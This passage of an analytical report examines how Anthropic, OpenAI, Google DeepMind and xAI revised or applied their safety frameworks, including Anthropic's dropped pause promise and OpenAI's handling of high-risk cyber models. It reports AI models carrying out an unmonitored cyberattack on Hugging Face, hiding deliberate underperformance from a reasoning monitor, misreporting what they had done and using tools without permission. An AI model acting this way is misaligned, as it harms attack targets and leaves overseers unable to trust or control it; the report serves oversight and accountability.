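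The rates also don't measure what happens inside a company. A developer might simplify its public text while tightening its internal procedures, or leave a strong promise in place and ignore it. Nobody yet knows whether 64% is unusual, because Zhu had no documents from other industries for comparison. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary effort to classify how internet platforms notify users when they change their terms, may eventually provide a comparison.

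### What other monitors found

SaferAI reached a similar view of two revisions using a different method. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that outsiders can compare versions of a framework even when a developer rewrites it.

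Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both lost marks. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0 this became "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell which body was responsible. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and instead said it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but changed that to "may notify".

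SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes and concluded that outsiders could not easily tell adaptation from weakening. Zhu's counts support this for Google DeepMind, which weakened 17 commitments in version 3.0 and fully announced none of them. The counts for xAI are more mixed, with 17 commitments weakened, 10 strengthened and 7 added in the revision that SaferAI reviewed. SaferAI listed only changes that lowered a score, so its list alone makes xAI's revision look more one-sided than it was.

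The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader and relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

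The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger limits. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel was not neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panellists, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only average grades, so outsiders can't see how much a grade depends on one or two reviewers.

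These leanings are a reason to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less for the claim about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the texts. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

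Several of the retreats that the Future of Life Institute criticised were public. Zhu coded Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause, OpenAI's clause on competitors and Meta's replacement of "Do not release" as announced. Google DeepMind's provision on competitors, however, was among the 17 weakenings that the company did not fully announce. Unannounced changes are therefore only part of the difficulty for overseers. When a company openly weakens an important promise, the overseer knows what has changed but may have no power to stop it.

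The index also has a small baseline problem. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter edition to C in the summer edition, but between the two, the Future of Life Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The lower grade could reflect OpenAI's conduct, the new indicators or the change in reviewers.

All of these assessments appear months after the changes they describe. The Midas Project's Watchtower, which also tracks violations, is meant to log edits as they happen. Such logging is useful in cases like Meta's replaced file, where the change can't be detected from the version number. It also preserves evidence. Zhu had to recover fourteen old files from the Internet Archive, and three known versions could not be found.

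A log of edits can't provide a rate, however. To say that a developer failed to announce 64% of its changes, someone has to find all the changes, including those the developer announced properly, and apply the same definition of "material" to each. Zhu points out that Watchtower has no such measure and no test of how reliably it classifies edits. The Midas Project is also an advocate. It argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the standards by which they are graded, and that these standards are largely inadequate. Overseers can best use Watchtower as an alert to compare two texts.

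### A promise that stayed the same

Unlike safety frameworks, the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have not changed every few months. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

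The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Even this text changed. In July 2023 the commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could have released its best model yet without the commitments applying to it.

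Still, Wang and colleagues could judge every company against the same eight commitments, and another team could reuse the 30 indicators to see whether the companies have improved. Anyone reassessing the safety frameworks would first have to establish which promises were still in force.

The promises were unclear even though their wording was fixed. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, about one in four, and Wang and colleagues attributed much of this to ambiguity in the commitments. For instance, it is unclear what a company would have to do to "empower" its trust and safety teams. Some high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies received full marks if their AI generated neither.

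The low scores are also hard to interpret because a company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might guard its model weights well and have good security reasons for not describing how. The 17% average measures what companies had shown the public about their security, which could be much less than they had done. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested that companies report publicly on their progress after six months.

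## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause?

Zhu coded the removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally as an announced change, meaning that anyone who read the company's account in February 2026 knew the commitment was gone. People still disagree about what exactly Anthropic had promised and whether it was entitled to withdraw the promise.

### The original promise

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) required the company to wait if it became able to build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy presented this as a consequence of the whole scheme, which "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, delay their deployment, or both. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures fall behind.

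Anthropic's commitment to pause was implied, but it followed logically from what the company expressly promised, just as someone who promises never to drive with faulty brakes has also promised to stop when the brakes fail.

Anthropic widened the exceptions to its commitment. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The October 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, so the commitment now depended on how careful Anthropic's rivals were. Anthropic does not include this change among the eleven it lists for the October 2024 version in the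 changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It describes that update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

The promise to pause was also only as definite as the safeguards it referred to. In 2023 Anthropic committed to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a similar commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Two months later it activated ASL-3, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". If a model had needed ASL-4 safeguards at that point, an outsider could not have said what Anthropic had to finish before it could end the pause.

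Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026:

| Version | In effect from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Loosened the rules for testing and widened the exception for rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds and stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
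| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause and introduced risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Stated that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
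| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Limited who on its staff must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

### Late tests and a narrower security standard

The first evidence of how Anthropic treated its own rules came in October 2024. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
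- It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- It left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the policy's sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Three days probably made no difference, but the last two affect whether a test would catch a dangerous model. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed if it can reason first. Without the buffer, Anthropic could not show that it had any margin between tests in that domain.

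Anthropic addressed three of the four shortfalls by changing the rule. It extended the interval from three months to six, stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect its results. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps. It extended the interval because the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and it replaced the buffer because nobody could predict it with confidence. Still, the new text would have permitted three of the four shortfalls, and outsiders knew about them only because Anthropic had reviewed itself and published the result. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year, so such disclosures would depend less on the company's candour.

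The security change in May 2025 came much closer in time to a decision about a model. ASL-3's standard for protecting model weights from theft had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning employees with the highest level of skill who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time no more than 17 days later.

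Anthropic called this a minor revision, published a redline and gave its reasons. For AI that automates research, the company mainly feared sabotage by the model, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights. For biological and chemical weapons, it feared that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

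The argument about sabotage is convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Such a theft may be very unlikely, and Anthropic may have been right to put its effort elsewhere. But it raised and settled the question just before the answer mattered, and neither of its notes on the revision explains whether it could have met the older standard in time, which a regulator would have wanted to know first.

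### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and limits on who is exempt from them.

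For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. This would probably require security good enough to stop theft by most governments, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic presented some of these measures as its own obligations under the old policy, but it now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

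Anthropic still undertakes to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern models that it classes as "highly capable", which means that they cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the wording of version 3.4:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
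- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs.

A single careless rival close behind releases Anthropic from both duties to delay, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The remaining commitments therefore apply mainly when a delay would put Anthropic at little disadvantage. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

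Suppose Anthropic has a model that needs stronger safeguards than ASL-3, will take four months to build them, and expects a careless rival to release an equally capable model in two. Under the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic would have to wait, since one careless rival would not normally count as an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 version, it could proceed with weaker safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Under version 3.4, it could proceed without invoking any exception. It would have to explain the decision in a risk report, and if the comparison with rivals played a major role, its board and the Trust would have to approve that report.

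In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, after readers found the text unclear on this point. The addition gives overseers nothing to enforce, because Anthropic could already pause without a policy saying so.

The thresholds have also kept changing. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold is stricter in that it requires less damage, but it appears to require more ability. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to work out from the redline which models have moved in or out of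 scope. The new text has one advantage as a baseline, because it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the level of risk unclear. It supported a large trial involving laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have released more powerful models before the results are ready.

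This kind of doubt does not by itself make an if-then commitment unworkable. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, it applied them as a precaution, at what it called reasonable cost. A pause of unknown length would be a far more expensive precaution.

That expense gives the company an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a pause. Williams and Freund include this second problem in their account of the company's reasoning. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so this was hardly concealment. But commercial pressure could influence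 such a subjective judgement without anyone noticing, including the people making it.

Removing the penalty reduces that pressure, but it also gives staff less reason to treat work on safeguards as urgent. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. The company also still has an incentive not to call a model "highly capable", because doing so can oblige it to delay or to submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review. Instead of removing the penalty, Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It favours something close to this for the industry as a whole, with third parties judging whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

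Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its Security Level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

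How much a lone pause would achieve depends on how others respond. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic's own strategy assumes that rivals respond to its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how other companies became interested in its responsible practices after losing recruits over them. If he is right, rivals might copy some restraint too. They might equally copy a retreat, which Williams and Freund fear because many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP.

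### What readers thought they had been promised

Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe in a stronger promise than the one it now describes, and the policy itself gives them good evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by calling the RSP a "public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens the same way. The exception for rivals was in a footnote, not in either opening sentence.

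Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause its biggest change. Williams and Freund note that critics think the old commitment was stronger than this suggests, and that Anthropic gave the impression the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The critics are right about how an ordinary reader would have understood the opening sentence. Anthropic can point to the footnote, but if it wanted credit for the promise in that sentence, it should have expected people to hold it to that promise.

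Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else.

They preferred the last. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and it now promised risk reports that also cover some models used only inside the company. But they thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

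Williams and Freund's view rests partly on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If so, the loss in safety is small, but the old promise also helped overseers, because releasing an unprotected model would have been a breach that attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Williams and Freund acknowledge that a risk report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release would not provoke the same reaction. However, Anthropic kept its commitment to ASL-3, the only demanding level it had defined in detail. It dropped the obligation to eventually define the higher levels or stop.

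The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals introduced with version 3.0, partly makes up for this. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. However, they are often more specific than the old ASL-4. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic aimed to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date, and records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 after comparing its system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic graded itself, but sceptics can at least see what the original goal was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October roadmap included another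 goal that is due soon, a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

### Did the rewrite break the policy?

The rewrite appears to have followed Anthropic's rules. From the start, the RSP allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and it made no exception for the promise to pause. Anthropic published version 3.0 and explained its reasoning on the day the new version took effect. The announcement does not describe the board's decision, so outsiders have to trust that the vote and the consultation took place.

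Anthropic would have broken the policy if it had already built a model that the old text required it to hold back. The company says it made the change before reaching the higher levels. The determination about Opus 4.6 supports this, but Anthropic itself had called that judgement uncomfortably subjective, and outsiders could not independently confirm it.

The larger weakness is in the amendment rule. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share a new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it can change the policy without advance notice. If Anthropic were about to break a commitment, it could replace that commitment the same day without violating the policy, as long as the board agreed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this in February 2026. But the rule allows Anthropic to follow its current policy without doing what it had previously said it would do, and an overseer who checks only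 for compliance with the current policy will miss this.

### A delay by choice

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting a model to act on human intentions and values, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

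The delay counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic slowed down alone, although Amodei described leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. That seems to conflict with the claim that unilateral restraint is self-defeating, but the two are compatible if a company can tolerate a six-week delay but not an open-ended one, which the old promise might have required.

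As a baseline, the delay is much weaker than the 2023 promise. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has named no test that the new model or its safeguards must pass. Someone with access to the company could confirm when pretraining started, but not whether Anthropic was right to start it. Amodei's broader assurance also depends on what the company believes, which an outsider cannot test. He considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

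Anthropic's new waiting period is easier to check because its length is fixed. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. However, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei proposed a longer wait for the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Williams and Freund argued in the spring that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei does so in his essay. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, with government agencies or licensed outside organisations doing the testing. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that it would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic could not amend it.

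## What happened when models reached limits set by OpenAI and xAI?

Anthropic says no model had triggered its promise to pause by the time it dropped that promise. OpenAI and xAI have both had models that reached a limit in their frameworks, so an overseer can more directly compare what each company did with what it had written.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The rating triggers requirements for security and for safeguards against misuse by customers. For large-scale internal deployment of a High model, OpenAI wrote that it would also "Require safeguards meeting High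 standard against misalignment". Misalignment here means a model causing harm that nobody asked it to cause.

According to The Midas Project, OpenAI's safety report for the model was inconsistent about its safeguards. OpenAI said in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defense, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the misalignment safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI added that it had no robust way to test for this ability. The Midas Project described the case as "Evading the rules" and cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who both concluded that the wording was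 not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Where the framework describes the risks that the required safeguards address, it mentions models that combine hacking skill with long-range autonomy and so could get around OpenAI's monitoring and its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. A reader could reasonably infer that OpenAI had only such models in mind. But the requirement doesn't include that condition, although OpenAI could easily have added it.

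An appendix to the framework is stronger evidence against OpenAI. It lists five kinds of argument that can show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would establish with tests of long-range autonomy. Under the appendix, a model without this ability satisfies the requirement, but OpenAI treated such a model as exempt from it.

The difference matters because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy. If OpenAI must still satisfy the requirement, it needs evidence about autonomy, or one of the other four arguments, before its staff use the model widely. If the requirement applies only to models that have demonstrated autonomy, OpenAI benefits from having no test, because nobody can show that a model has the ability.

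The problem dates back to April 2025, when version 2 of OpenAI's framework split up the Model Autonomy category from the December 2023 original. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category with thresholds, but moved long-range autonomy to a list of research categories without thresholds because it considered its account of the threat too immature. It disclosed the move at the time. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence depended on long-range autonomy, for which it had no threshold or reliable test.

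Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow its published framework. The allegation is that OpenAI broke that law as well as its own policy, which may be true if the critics are right about the clause. The clause covers only large-scale internal deployment, so an investigator would also have to establish how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which outsiders cannot observe.

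The Midas Project reported no ruling or penalty, and pointed out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their recommendation. The board can reverse a decision, and employees can report suspected violations.

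### A break-in during testing

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack without human direction. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the breach to an unreleased model, so the harm occurred before OpenAI had decided whether to release the model publicly.

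OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had focused its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

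After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company therefore had adequate protection but was not using it in its own tests. Version 2 of the framework allows this gap. At the High level, it requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. A test run might not count as either kind of deployment.

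The February dispute therefore concerned a real danger, since the misalignment clause was meant for models that could get around sandboxes and monitoring inside OpenAI. But a stricter reading of the clause in February would not necessarily have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could have applied full safeguards to the models its staff used every day and still left a test run unmonitored.

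### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

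OpenAI had reached its conclusion the evening before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

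The Critical threshold led to the tighter restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to harden its training systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for the rating. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that it had attacked a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

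The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra was still only High, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. It chose the stricter rating, although in February it had chosen a less demanding reading of its own framework.

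OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days". The widely available version refuses much more security work than the version for approved defenders. When OpenAI tested them on writing exploits that prove a flaw is real, the widely available version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the defenders' version completed 92%.

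### Did OpenAI follow its rules for a Critical model?

Version 2 was still in force throughout these weeks, so it is the right text for judging what OpenAI did.

| What version 2 set out for the Critical level | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls, let compliant work continue, and restarted its large training run on 28 August |
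| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the plans for release | Encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated risky work from the internet, monitored all tool use and required alignment tests before internal use |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, then rated Astra Critical under the old text |
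| Let leadership decide on release after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The group made its recommendation, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient |

Whether OpenAI complied with the first rule depends on when the duty to halt began. The duty applies to a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by the time it assigned that rating on 1 September. If OpenAI only expects a model to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but not a halt. On this reading, OpenAI complied. A stricter reader would date the duty from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating, and object that some work on Astra continued after that.

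Even the stricter reader would need to know when OpenAI specified its Critical standard, because the duty to halt ends at that point. The framework does not contain that standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards and required security practices for High models, but has no equivalent for Critical ones. The system card describes in detail what OpenAI did for Astra, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI chose those safeguards to meet an existing standard or settled on a standard that they could meet.

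OpenAI could have set the standard in advance by updating its framework before August. It had expected to publish an update before any model reached Critical, and had separately committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. But a review does not have to lead to a new version, and OpenAI was still using the April 2025 text when Astra arrived.

The judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient can also be disputed. One safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping such signs out. In one test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform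 secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This matters for a framework built on thresholds, because a model that can hide its abilities can appear to be below one. It does not undermine Astra's Critical rating, since a model that was holding back would be more capable than its scores suggest. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never tried.

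Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, but none had a vote on whether to release it. Four private companies looked for ways around its safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK AI Security Institute had little time for its tests and could not complete those in which Astra worked as an agent. It drew no overall conclusion about how easy the model is to monitor. OpenAI kept its full safeguards report private and published a summary, partly because the details could help attackers. Outsiders who doubted the release decision could dispute the summary but could not see all the evidence OpenAI's leadership had relied on.

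OpenAI handled one change to its tests well. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones, which could have made Astra impossible to compare with earlier models. But it ran Astra on the retired tests one last time and published the scores. Astra stayed below the limit on all six tests, so anyone can see that the switch did not affect its rating. In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High level because models had become too good at them for the results to be informative.

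OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current one and would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. This could close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI gave no date for the new version, and the Astra system card, last updated on 29 September, still uses version 2's definition of Critical.

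OpenAI announced the rewrite while Astra was waiting for a rating, when overseers have most reason to suspect that a company will loosen a rule. But OpenAI applied the old thresholds to Astra and published the result. Overseers can use that result as a baseline. When the new version appears, they can check whether Astra would still be Critical under it and whether OpenAI would still have to halt development.

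### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The new model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

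OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a developer's own tests can stop a release. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something commercially valuable. The decision also supports comparing each model with its predecessor, since GPT-6.1 Astra's decline from the previous model was large enough on its own to fail the test.

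However, the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet is not in the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 sets no limit on how often a model may deceive its users. It lists deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards, and accepts "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception as part of the evidence that a model is safe. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would have found it hard to show that the company had broken a commitment. OpenAI's managers stopped this release because they took the test results seriously, and outsiders cannot make them do so next time.

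### xAI's limit on lying

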